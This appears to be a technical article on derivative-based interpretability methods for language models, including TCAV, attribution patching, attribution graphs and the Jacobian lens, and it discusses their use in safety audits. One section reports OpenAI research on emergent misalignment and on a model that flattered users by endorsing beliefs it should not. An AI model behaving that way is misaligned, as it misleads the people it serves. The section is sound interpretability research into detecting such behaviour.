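# Do Derivative Measures in Activation Space Inherit the Failures of Gradient Saliency Maps?

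## Gradients, saliency maps and activations

A saliency map explains a neural network's output by scoring how much each element of the input, such as a pixel in an image or a word in a text, influences that output. Most versions compute the score from a derivative, the rate at which the output changes as the element changes. Researchers have made such maps for image classifiers since at least 2013. From about 2017 on, tests showed that many maps miss real causes of the output, barely change when random numbers replace the network's learned weights, or change under alterations that don't affect the network's behavior.

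A newer family of measures also uses derivatives, but takes them with respect to a language model's internal state instead of its input. The most prominent is the Jacobian lens, which turns an internal state into a ranked list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the lens in July 2026, recommends it for safety audits.

### The gradient as a local slope

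A trained neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers x (for an image, the brightness of every pixel) and returns other numbers, such as a score for each kind of object in its training data. Training sets the function's constants, called weights. Once these are fixed, the network is a very large but ordinary mathematical expression that anyone with the weights can differentiate.

The gradient of an output f at an input x, written ∇f(x), is the list of its partial derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which f would change if one input element moved slightly and the others stayed put. Together the entries give the first-order approximation

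f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·d

where d is the change in the input and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The approximation replaces the network, in the neighborhood of x, by a linear function. For small enough d it is as good as one likes. For a change of a given size the gradient alone offers no guarantee, because it carries no information about how the function bends further out.

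A toy network with a single input shows that the linear approximation can be accurate for small changes and inaccurate for large ones. Let f(x) = (2x − 1)². At x = 3, the output is 25 and the slope is 20. If the input rises by 0.01, the approximation predicts that the output will rise by 0.2, and the true rise is 0.2004. If the input drops to 0, the approximation predicts a fall of 60, but the output falls by 24.

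### Saliency methods

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, in which the score for a class is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, so they used the gradient of the class score at that image as the weights. Their map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel or, for a color image, the largest absolute value among the color channels. This *plain gradient* method needs only one backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the network's output back to its input.

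*Gradient times input* multiplies each derivative by the value of the input element, giving element i the score x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the reason for the extra factor with a linear model in which an investor's capital after ten years will be C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to C when invested in x₂. But if the investor holds $100,000 in x₁ and $1,000 in x₂, then x₁ supplies $105,000 of the final capital and x₂ only $10,000, which reverses the ranking. A drawback of the multiplication is that an element whose value is 0 always scores 0. If black is coded as 0, the pixels of a black ball on a white background will all score 0, even when the classifier correctly recognizes the ball.

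*Integrated gradients*, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, replaces the slope at one point by the average slope along a straight line. The line runs from a baseline x′, such as an all-black image, to the actual input:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The scores then add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*. In the toy network with a baseline of 0, the average slope between 0 and 3 is 8, and 8 × 3 = 24, which is the difference between the two outputs. Gradient times input gives 60 for the same case. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 evaluations of the network. The user chooses the baseline, and different baselines can give different scores.

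Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that a pixel's derivative can vary widely between two images that no person could tell apart. They suspected that this variation produced the speckle in raw gradient maps. Their method averages the gradient maps of n copies of the image, each with random noise added. They recommended noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values and saw little gain beyond 50 copies. They had no ground truth, so they judged by eye whether the maps looked more coherent.

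*Guided backpropagation* changes the backward pass. Many networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A true gradient passes back through a ReLU only where the unit's input was positive. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) added a rule that also sets to zero every negative gradient arriving from the layers above. If four units have inputs 1, 2, −1 and −10 and arriving gradients 0.4, −0.5, 1.1 and −0.1, the ordinary rule sends back 0.4, −0.5, 0 and 0, while the guided rule sends back 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. The pictures come out sharper, but Springenberg and colleagues point out that the numbers are no longer a true gradient. A failure of guided backpropagation is therefore not necessarily a failure of derivatives.

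*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) runs the backward pass only as far as the last convolutional layer of an image network, not to the pixels. That layer holds a stack of small grids A^k, each recording how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place in the image. Grad-CAM takes the derivative of the class score y with respect to every cell and averages it over each grid to get one weight α_k per pattern. The map is ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k), the weighted sum of the grids with negative values set to zero. It is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks used in the paper, and multiplying it by a guided backpropagation map gives the finer-grained *guided Grad-CAM*. Grad-CAM differentiated with respect to internal activations before the language-model tools did, but its output is still a picture laid over the input.

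### The parts of a transformer

Today's language models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe them in the form that suits interpretability work best. The model first cuts its text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector of d numbers for each token, the token's *embedding*. The vector at each position then goes through a stack of *layers*, and each layer adds something to it:

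h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feedforward output

The running total h is the *residual stream*. Its values at a given layer are the model's activations there, and the d-dimensional space containing them is that layer's *activation space*.

*Attention* moves information between positions. At each position, an attention head forms a weighted sum of transformed vectors from that position and the ones before it, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. A change to the activation at position t can therefore affect only position t and later positions. The *feedforward* part works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

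Modern models apply *normalization* before each of these parts and once more at the very end. A common kind divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then rescales each entry by a learned factor. Doubling the vector therefore leaves the result unchanged. Moving the final residual stream along its own direction only changes its length, so the derivative of every output in that direction is zero.

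Multiplying the *unembedding matrix* W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, by the normalized final vector gives the *logits*, one score per token. The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials, so a token's probability can rise merely because other tokens' logits have fallen. Simonyan and colleagues gave this as their reason for using raw class scores when they synthesized a typical image of a class. The same choice between logit and probability arises for every derivative taken in a language model.

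Words are discrete, so saliency methods for text take the derivative with respect to each token's embedding. This gives each token a gradient vector of d numbers, where d is the embedding dimension. Researchers commonly reduce this vector to a single number by taking its length or, for gradient times input, its dot product with the embedding.

### Directions, features and steering

A single coordinate of the residual stream seldom means anything by itself, so researchers look at *directions* instead. A direction is a vector v in activation space, and the dot product h·v measures how much of v is present in the activation h. The linear representation hypothesis says that concepts correspond to directions. This holds by construction at the output, where each token's logit is the dot product of the normalized final vector with that token's row of W_U. In earlier layers it is an empirical claim.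 *From Weights to Activations* (2026) lists sentiment, language identity, truthfulness and political ideology among the concepts for which researchers have reported directions.

A direction in activation space may not represent the concept it is taken to represent. Researchers usually find one by collecting two groups of examples that differ in the concept, such as truthful and untruthful statements, and subtracting one group's mean activation from the other's. Models appear to represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, known as *superposition*. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that the recovered direction may therefore contain anything else that varied with the concept in the examples. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that such directions reflect the model's probability distribution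 over possible answers, and that they match a human concept only to the extent that the human labels line up with that distribution.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small, separate network that learns directions without labels. Researchers train it on a large collection of activations while the language model stays fixed. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers, typically z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), and its decoder approximates h with a sum of learned directions weighted by the entries of z. A penalty during training keeps most entries of z at zero. Each entry, together with its decoder direction, is a *feature*. Researchers name a feature by inspecting the texts that activate it most strongly, or by adding its direction to the model's activations and observing what changes.

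That kind of intervention is *steering*. A *steering vector* v is a direction that one adds to the residual stream at some layer while the model runs, with a coefficient α that sets the strength, so that h becomes h + αv. The first-order approximation carries over directly:

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + α ∇f(h)·v

Here f(h) is any output of interest, such as a logit, as a function of the activation h. Its derivative in the direction v, ∇f(h)·v, predicts the effect of very weak steering. Steering in practice is stronger, and its results are uneven. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested steering vectors on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. Their effects varied from sample to sample and were unreliable for many behaviors. Braun's explanation is that no single direction approximates those behaviors well.

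### One backward pass, every layer

The backward pass computes ∇f(h) on the way to the input gradient. In the toy network from earlier, the input x = 3 gives an internal activation h = 2x − 1 = 5 and an output y = h² = 25. The backward pass first computes the derivative of y with respect to h, which is 2h = 10. By the chain rule, it then multiplies this by the derivative of h with respect to x, which is 2, to get the slope at the input, 20. The derivative with respect to h also estimates the effect of changing h directly. If someone leaves x alone and sets h to 5.01, the predicted rise in y is 0.1 and the actual rise is 0.1001.

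A real transformer differs only in size. A single backward pass from one logit computes its derivative with respect to the residual stream at every layer and position, ending with the input embeddings. If the output is a vector, its derivatives form a *Jacobian matrix*, and the standard method needs one backward pass for each entry of the output. The refinements are just as easy to apply to internal activations. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019), for example, restates integrated gradients for an intermediate layer.

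A small change to an input usually gives another possible input, but the network computes its activations from text, and there may be no text that would produce h + αv. The derivative is just as well defined for activations as for inputs, but it may describe the network's response to a state that never occurs.

The new measures use the same calculus as saliency maps at a different place in the network. They should therefore share any failure that arises because a derivative is only a local slope. Failures that arise from pixels, or from altered backward rules like that of guided backpropagation, might not affect them.

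## Derivatives taken at a single input: concept sensitivity, attribution patching and feature attribution

The simplest derivative measures in activation space use a *pointwise derivative*, which is the slope of the output at the activation h that a single input produces. If f is the output of interest and v a direction, the slope is ∇f(h)·v, which also predicts the effect of very weak steering along v. Some measures combine slopes from many inputs, but they compute each one at its own input's activation. The measures differ in how they choose v, what they multiply the slope by, and whether they differentiate the real network or a simplified one.

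### Testing with concept activation vectors

Saliency maps explain one picture at a time, so a person using them to find out whether a classifier relies on stripes to recognize zebras has to guess. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed *testing with concept activation vectors* (TCAV), which gives one number for a named concept and a whole class of images. The user defines the concept with examples, so it doesn't have to be one of the network's labels.

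To test stripes, the user collects photos of striped things and a set of random photos, runs both through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the vector v perpendicular to that surface, pointing to the striped side, is the *concept activation vector*. For each zebra image x, with activation h(x), the user computes the derivative of the zebra logit f in the direction v:

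S(x) = ∇f(h(x))·v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. A score of 0.9 means that for 90 percent of these images, a small step toward stripes in activation space would raise the zebra logit. The formula has no term for how much stripe the activation already contains.

A high score means little on its own, because the classifier will return some vector even for two sets of random photos. If the gradients for most zebra images point roughly the same way, almost any vector will have a positive slope for nearly all the images or for nearly none. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector, typically 500 times, against different random photos, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5 on average. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version that compares the concept's scores with those of vectors fitted to pairs of random sets,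 and accepts the concept if p is below 0.01. The random vectors' scores usually average close to 0.5. In one network, the dots concept got high scores for zebras at some layers, and the test rejected it. But every run reuses the same concept photos, so anything else those photos share will also be consistent across runs and can pass the test.

In two widely used image classifiers, Kim and colleagues found that red mattered for fire engines and that a "female" concept mattered for aprons, although nobody had trained the networks to recognize gender. To test TCAV on a case with a known answer, they also wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each on a set with a different share of wrong captions. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed roughly how much it relied on the image. TCAV scores closely tracked this accuracy. For cucumbers,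 for example, both the accuracy and the score of the image concept rose as the captions became less reliable.

Fifty people looked at saliency maps of some of the same networks, made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They correctly judged whether the image or the caption was more important 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The result favors TCAV, which replaces a person's reading of a picture with a count for a named concept. But TCAV's derivative is no better than the ones used for the maps, and the method can't help with a concept that nobody thought to test.

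A medical example is closer to an audit. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, the concept for a type of aneurysm typical of more severe disease scored rather high for grade 1. The network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor the researchers consulted wanted it to give the aneurysms less weight.

Counting signs ignores the size of each slope. If S(x) is 0.001 for 90 images and −5 for the other 10, the score is still 0.9. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out that a slope of exactly zero counts the same as a negative one, so a concept with no influence can get the same score as a strongly negative one. Where the true slope is near zero, small errors in v flip the sign. More example photos make v more accurate, but the score can stay as unstable as before. Schnoor and colleagues replace each image's 0 or 1 with Φ(αS(x)), where Φ is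 the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α sets its steepness. A slope near zero then counts as about one half. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) showed that an adversary can also attack the original method.

Concept vectors remain in use for checking bias. Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, studied two systems that grade spoken English. One uses BERT, a language model that reads a transcript, and the other uses Whisper, a speech recognition model that also receives the audio. The output is a grade from 0 to 6 and not a class, so they replaced the count of signs by an average over speakers of

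1 − cos(v, ∇F(h))

where F is the predicted grade and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A value of 1 means that moving toward the concept leaves the grade unchanged to first order, and a value below 1 means that it raises the grade.

The study distinguishes whether a layer encodes a concept from whether the grade is sensitive to it, which an auditor can easily confuse. At one layer of the Whisper grader, a linear classifier could tell the speaker's gender with 85 percent accuracy, yet the sensitivity was 1.02, which means there was almost no slope along the gender direction. In the BERT grader, the value for Dutch as a first language fell from 0.91 at one layer to 0.52 at the next. Human examiners also gave Dutch speakers 0.82 points more than the other speakers on average, so Labroo and colleagues do not treat this apparent bias toward Dutch speakers as proof of unfairness.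 They also fitted the concept vectors to the output of a sparse autoencoder. This made the concepts easier to classify but moved the Dutch value from 0.52 back to 0.92, so the choice of direction can largely hide a sensitivity.

The second BERT layer has only 20 dimensions, so it is important to compare its results with random vectors. The cosine between a fixed vector and a random one typically has a magnitude of about 0.22 in 20 dimensions, against about 0.02 in the 2,048 dimensions of the Whisper layer. The value of 1.11 for female speakers at the BERT layer is well within the range expected for random vectors, and the classifier there could hardly detect gender.

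### Attribution patching

TCAV requires a named concept, whereas *activation patching* tests which parts of a model matter for a behavior by replacing their activations one at a time and measuring the effect. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* illustrates it with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a language model should continue with "Mary". In a second prompt, Mary gives the bag and the right answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces a single activation with its value from the other, and lets the run continue. The resulting change in the logit difference ("Mary" minus "John") measures how much that activation matters for tracking who gave the bag.

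Every replacement needs its own forward pass. *Attribution patching*, which Nanda introduced as a shortcut, estimates all the changes at once from the gradient. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the estimate for a component n as

Î(n) = (n(x_ref) − n(x_clean)) · ∂L/∂n

Here x_clean is the prompt that shows the behavior, x_ref is the reference prompt that supplies the replacement, and L is the measured quantity, such as the difference between the two logits. The formula uses the true derivative at n(x_clean). It has the form of gradient times input, but replaces the input with the difference between two actual activations.

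For one pair of prompts and 10,000 components, activation patching takes 10,000 forward passes, plus one ordinary run on each prompt. Attribution patching takes the two ordinary runs and a single backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching reduces compute by a factor of about 2,500. The reduction is larger when the model is divided into more components. Nanda estimated a 30,000-fold speedup for testing every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in the much larger Chinchilla 70B, which is too many to patch one at a time.

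The estimate depends on which run the slope is taken from. In the toy network from earlier, where y = h², let the clean run have h = 5 and the reference run h = −1. Replacing 5 with −1 lowers y by 24, but the estimate is 10 × (−6) = −60. A researcher can also patch in the other direction, from the clean run into the reference run, as Nanda does. Replacing −1 with 5 raises y by 24, but the slope at −1 is −2, so the estimate is −2 × 6 = −12, which has the wrong sign. Nanda reports that the approximation is decent for small pieces of the model, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for the whole residual stream. The approximation also misses components whose slope is close to zero at the starting point.

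Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to the connections between components. In a small model that completes program documentation, the estimates matched the results of actual patching only weakly (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. Overall, ranking connections by the size of the estimate was still at least as good as an automated search based on actual patching at recovering the subnetworks that earlier researchers had identified by hand. A rough estimate is apparently enough to pick out the few connections that matter, at least on the three tasks tested, though the hand-identified subnetworks are themselves imperfect.

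Because the scores depend on the slope of L, L must not be at a minimum on the clean run. Syed and colleagues give the example of a metric that measures how far the output has moved from the model's own unpatched output. On the unpatched run this metric is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero and every component scores zero. Slope-based scores also vary strongly from one input to another, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes in its review of such methods, so researchers average them over many pairs of prompts. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values first, so that the scores of a component that helps on some pairs and hurts on others don't cancel out. A common variant borrows from integrated gradients and needs more passes through the model. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses this variant throughout.

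A high score is only a reason to test the component. Kramár and colleagues recommend running the actual patch on components in descending order of absolute score. Checking the top 100 of 10,000 adds only 100 forward passes and removes the false positives. It misses important components with low scores, so Nanda considers false negatives the more serious error.

### Attribution for sparse autoencoder features

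OpenAI has used the same first-order estimate to study *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as false health information, starts to behave badly in general. The components here are the features of a sparse autoencoder. OpenAI's earlier method compared the model before and after that training, picked the features whose activations differed most, and tested those by steering. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) select features with the estimate instead, because the features that differ most need not cause the bad behavior, and the shortlist may leave out the ones that do. The comparison also requires a closely related model without the behavior, which an auditor may not have.

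The new method needs only the misaligned model. The researchers sample several completions of the same prompt and pair one that shows the behavior with one that does not. For a given completion, let L be the log-loss, which is low when the model assigns the completion a high probability. Let a_t be the activation at token t of the prompt in a middle layer, ā the average activation over a large collection of prompts, and d_i the decoder direction of feature i. They want to know how much L would rise if the amount of d_i in a_t went back to its average. Measuring this takes a forward pass for every feature, and their autoencoder typically has about two million. So they use the gradient g_t of L with respect to a_t:

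δ_(i,t) = −(g_t·d_i) × ((a_t − ā)·d_i)

If the slope g_t·d_i is −0.2 and the activation contains 3 units more of the direction than average, δ is 0.6, the estimated rise in the loss if those 3 units were removed. When the activation contains only the average amount of the direction, δ is zero regardless of the slope. Dupre la Tour and Mossing explain that the gradient alone picks out features that could cause a completion, while δ picks out features that did.

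They average δ over the tokens of the prompt, subtract the value for the paired completion without the behavior, and average the results over all pairs. Both completions follow the same prompt, so the activations a_t are identical and only the gradients differ. In effect, the method takes the gradient of the difference between the two losses, much as attribution patching often takes the gradient of the difference between two logits.

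In the first case study, on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, they used 35 pairs of completions and kept the 100 features with the largest scores. The unembedding matrix mapped many of these features to words like "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral". They steered with each feature and had GPT-5 grade the new completions. Compared with the 100 features that the older method selected, more of these could push a model toward or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. A second study, with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, showed the same pattern.

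The top feature was the same in both studies. It was named the "provocative" feature because steering with it produced aggressive, incendiary text. It had the strongest effect of all the features tested, increasing misalignment by 53 percent in the first study and undesirable validation by 40 percent in the second. An auditor would conclude that two seemingly unrelated problems may share an internal cause.

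Steering intervenes on the model, so this evidence is better than a ranking alone. But the test somewhat favors the new method, because a steep slope along d_i already implies that adding d_i will make the bad completion more likely, while a difference in activation between two models does not. Steering also measures the effect of adding a feature, usually fairly strongly, whereas δ estimates how much the feature contributed to a completion the model produced without steering.

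The estimate's main limit, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge, is that it is decent only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the actual and average amounts of d_i, and it is poor on the plateau of an S-shaped function. They suggest integrated gradients as one remedy but use the plain formula. They also think the method works best on completions the model itself sampled, since text written by someone else has no cause inside the model to find.

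### Attribution graphs and the detached Jacobian

TCAV, attribution patching and OpenAI's method all use *true derivatives*, which are rates of change of the unmodified network. Other tools use *modified derivatives*. They run the network forward normally but treat some of the quantities it computes as constants during the backward pass, which changes the derivative without changing the output. Programmers call the instruction for this a *stop-gradient* or *detach*.

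Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use such a derivative to draw *attribution graphs*, diagrams of the steps from a prompt to a particular output token. They first train a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what the feedforward parts of the model do to their input. The nodes of the graph are the transcoder features active on the prompt, the prompt's token embeddings, the output logits, and error terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. With one transcoder per layer, as in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the edge from feature s to a later feature t has the weight

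A(s→t) = a_s × (d_s · J* e_t)

where a_s is the activation of s, d_s is the direction that s writes to the residual stream, e_t is the direction that t reads from it, and J* is the Jacobian between the two places. (Ameisen and colleagues let a feature write to several layers and add up the terms.) J* carries an asterisk because it is not the true Jacobian. Its backward pass holds constant the attention patterns, the divisors in the normalization steps and the outputs of the feedforward parts, whose work the transcoder features have taken over.

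With these parts frozen, everything between two features is linear, and the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for producing that word's first letter, and from there to the answer. An auditor is supposed to read the graph as a hypothesis about which intermediate steps led to the output. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for openly released models and describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses graphs with the same parts frozen to trace the origin of a direction that a linear classifier can read.

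The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph of the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which a graph with frozen attention patterns can't show. Such a graph includes the information that attention moved between positions but doesn't show why it was moved. The graph may also describe a different mechanism from the original model's, even though its sums are exact. The largest transcoder for their 18-layer model, run on its own, gave the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts, and the sums are exact on the prompt under study because error terms make up the difference. To check the graphs, the researchers changed the activity of individual features in the original model and found that the results were generally consistent with the graphs in direction, with some deviations.

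Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, freezes parts of the model for another purpose, to rewrite its whole computation on one prompt as a set of matrices. Each operation in many current transformers has the form A(x)·x, a matrix that depends on the input multiplied by the input. For normalization, A(x) is the division by the vector's size. For attention it contains the attention weights, and for the feedforward parts the *gates*, which are factors that scale each entry up or down. Golden freezes every A at its value for the actual prompt and differentiates what is left. The result is the *detached Jacobian* J⁺, one matrix for each input token, and it satisfies

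y = Σ_i J⁺_i x_i

where the x_i are the token embeddings and y is the vector from which the model predicts the next token. In a later version, Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, the two sides agree to within one part in 10¹³, for models with up to 14 billion parameters. The true Jacobian comes nowhere near reproducing y.

The toy network shows how an exact match of this kind can accompany a wrong prediction. If we write y = h² as h × h and freeze the first factor at 5, the slope is 5. Multiplying this frozen slope by h = 5 gives the output, 25, exactly, whereas the true slope of 10 gives 50. But when h rises to 5.01, the output rises by about 0.1, as the true slope predicts, while the frozen slope predicts a rise of only 0.05. Normalization is a more extreme case, because the true derivative along the final residual stream's own direction is zero, while the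 derivative with the divisor frozen is not.

The decomposition also isn't unique. A common feedforward design makes two transformed copies of its input, passes the first through a curved function, and multiplies the two entry by entry. Golden freezes the curved copy and differentiates the other. Freezing the second copy and the curved part of the first would give a different matrix that reproduces the same output just as exactly. The tiny error therefore confirms that the algebra and the code are right, but not that one matrix explains the model better than another.

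Golden reads the matrices by breaking each into its strongest components and translating these into tokens. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading components include plausible next words like "most" and "first" and, in the later layers, words related to bridges, roads and coasts. Golden also used the matrices computed for "The Golden Gate" to steer other sentences in three models, and a completion about a trip to Arizona mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. He calls this trial a pilot, as it has one example per model. A reader of the matrices can reasonably conclude how the parts of this prompt add up to this prediction, given the attention weights and gates that the prompt produced. Golden says that the matrices hold only at the exact input and change greatly a short distance away. He considers this a small drawback because real text never produces the embeddings in between, but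 it is a larger one for an auditor who wants to know what an intervention on the model would do.

Guided backpropagation also altered the backward pass, and such alterations are suspect because the result may depend little on what the model has learned. Freezing is a milder change because it still gives the exact derivative of the network with its attention patterns and gates fixed at the values the trained model computed on the prompt.

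### Properties of the measures

| Measure | What it differentiates | Where it takes the slope | What the slope multiplies | Derivative | Intended conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | A class logit, along a concept vector | The activation for each image of the class | Nothing; only the sign counts | True | Moving toward the concept would raise the class score for most images |
| Attribution patching | A behavior metric, often a difference between two logits | The activation in the run that receives the patch | The difference between a component's activations on two prompts | True | The component is worth testing with a real patch |
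| OpenAI's latent attribution | The log-loss of a completion, compared with that of a paired completion | The activations at the prompt's tokens | The amount of a feature's direction above its average | True | The feature probably helped cause the behavior and is worth testing by steering |
| Attribution graph | The input to a later feature, or a logit | The activations on one prompt | The activation of the earlier feature | Modified: attention patterns, normalization divisors and feedforward outputs frozen | The earlier feature fed the later one directly on this prompt |
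| Detached Jacobian | The final vector, or the output of a layer | The token embeddings of one prompt | The embeddings themselves | Modified: attention weights, normalization divisors and gates frozen | The prompt's tokens add up to the prediction in this way, with the frozen parts taken as given |

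## The Jacobian lens: a derivative averaged over many contexts

Every measure in the previous section takes its slope at the activation that one input produces. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses a slope averaged over a thousand texts. A researcher computes the average once for each layer of a model and can then apply it to any activation from that layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, develops the lens mainly on the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

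They average over many prompts because a derivative taken on one prompt reflects both the general tendency of a direction in activation space to make the model say a certain word and how the model uses that direction in that prompt. Averaging should keep the general tendency and cancel the prompt-specific part.

### From an activation to a list of words

Suppose the activation h_(ℓ,t) at layer ℓ and position t changes slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at position t and at every later position t′. To first order, the Jacobian ∂h_(final,t′)/∂h_(ℓ,t) describes this shift. It is a d × d matrix, where d is the dimension of the residual stream. The lens matrix is the mean of these Jacobians over positions and prompts:

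J_ℓ = E_(t, t′ ≥ t, prompt) [ ∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t) ]

The prompts are 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, similar to the text that models train on. Each sequence has 8,256 pairs of positions with t′ ≥ t, and t′ = t in only 128 of them, so nearly all the terms in the average describe effects on later tokens. The derivatives account for how attention patterns and normalization divisors respond to the change. Each sequence requires d backward passes.

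To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by the matrix and lets the model's own last steps do the rest:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Replacing all the layers after ℓ with J_ℓ gives a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the researcher looks at the tokens with the highest scores. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the highest-scoring tokens at Sonnet 4.5's middle layers include "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

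The lens takes the derivative only up to the final residual stream, then applies the final normalization as usual. If the derivative on a single prompt also included that normalization, multiplying it by the final activation would give zero for every token, because the length of the final vector doesn't affect the logits. As defined, J_ℓ is the identity matrix at the final layer, so the lens returns the model's actual output there.

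The row of W_U J_ℓ for token w is that token's *lens vector*, v_w. The final normalization rescales all the scores by the same factor (its learned weights can be folded into W_U), so the ranking of tokens depends on the dot products v_w·h. The lens vector is an average gradient and the score is its dot product with the activation h, so the J-lens is closer to gradient times input than to a plain gradient.

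The toy network y = h² illustrates the calculation. If the corpus contains the activations 1, 3 and 5, the slopes are 2, 6 and 10, and their mean is 6. The lens multiplies every activation by this mean, so an activation of 5 scores 30 and an activation of 0.5 scores 3, although the true slope at 0.5 is 1. The lists for two activations at the same layer can therefore differ only because the activations differ.

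Like gradient times input, the J-lens score uses zero as its baseline. Unlike attribution patching and OpenAI's method, the J-lens subtracts no reference activation, so any component shared by all activations at a layer contributes to every ranked list of tokens. A token can rank high in many contexts because of this shared component alone.

### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so enough lens vectors can usually be combined to reproduce any activation exactly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the number to k, usually at most 25, and define the *J-space* as the set of all sums of k lens vectors with no negative coefficients. The *J-space component* of an activation is the nearest such sum, which they find with a step-by-step search. The remainder is the activation minus this component.

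They chose 25 because, in the middle layers, about that many lens vectors typically improve the fit more than random directions do. Together these vectors explain at most 10 percent of the variance of the activations beyond what random directions explain. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise. From about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the model, they often name concepts related to the task, and in the last few layers they become predictions of the next token. The paper compares the middle band to a "global workspace", a neuroscience term for a store of information that many parts of the brain can use. The lens can be useful for audits whether or not that comparison holds.

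### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the *logit lens*, an older method that applies the unembedding matrix directly to a middle layer. It assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. The *tuned lens* instead uses a linear map plus a constant, trained for each layer so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible.

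A lens that closely matches the model's output can fail to show the steps that led to it. For one prompt that requires the model to identify Mars before answering "red", the J-lens lists show "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38 percent of the depth onward. The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but only word fragments before that.

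Gurnee and colleagues compared the methods on six sets of prompts in which the model must work out a known intermediate concept that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and larger on four other sets, including multilingual questions and rhymes. On the two-step questions, removing the J-lens vector for the concept also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' vectors for it.

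However, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues see this as an advantage because they want the steps, not the answer. Their comparison supports that view for prompts where someone already knows the steps. An auditor has no easy check on other prompts, because agreement with the output doesn't show that a list is right.

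The researchers also varied the recipe:

- The version they use for Sonnet 4.5 takes the derivative of the second-to-last layer's residual stream, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the lists.
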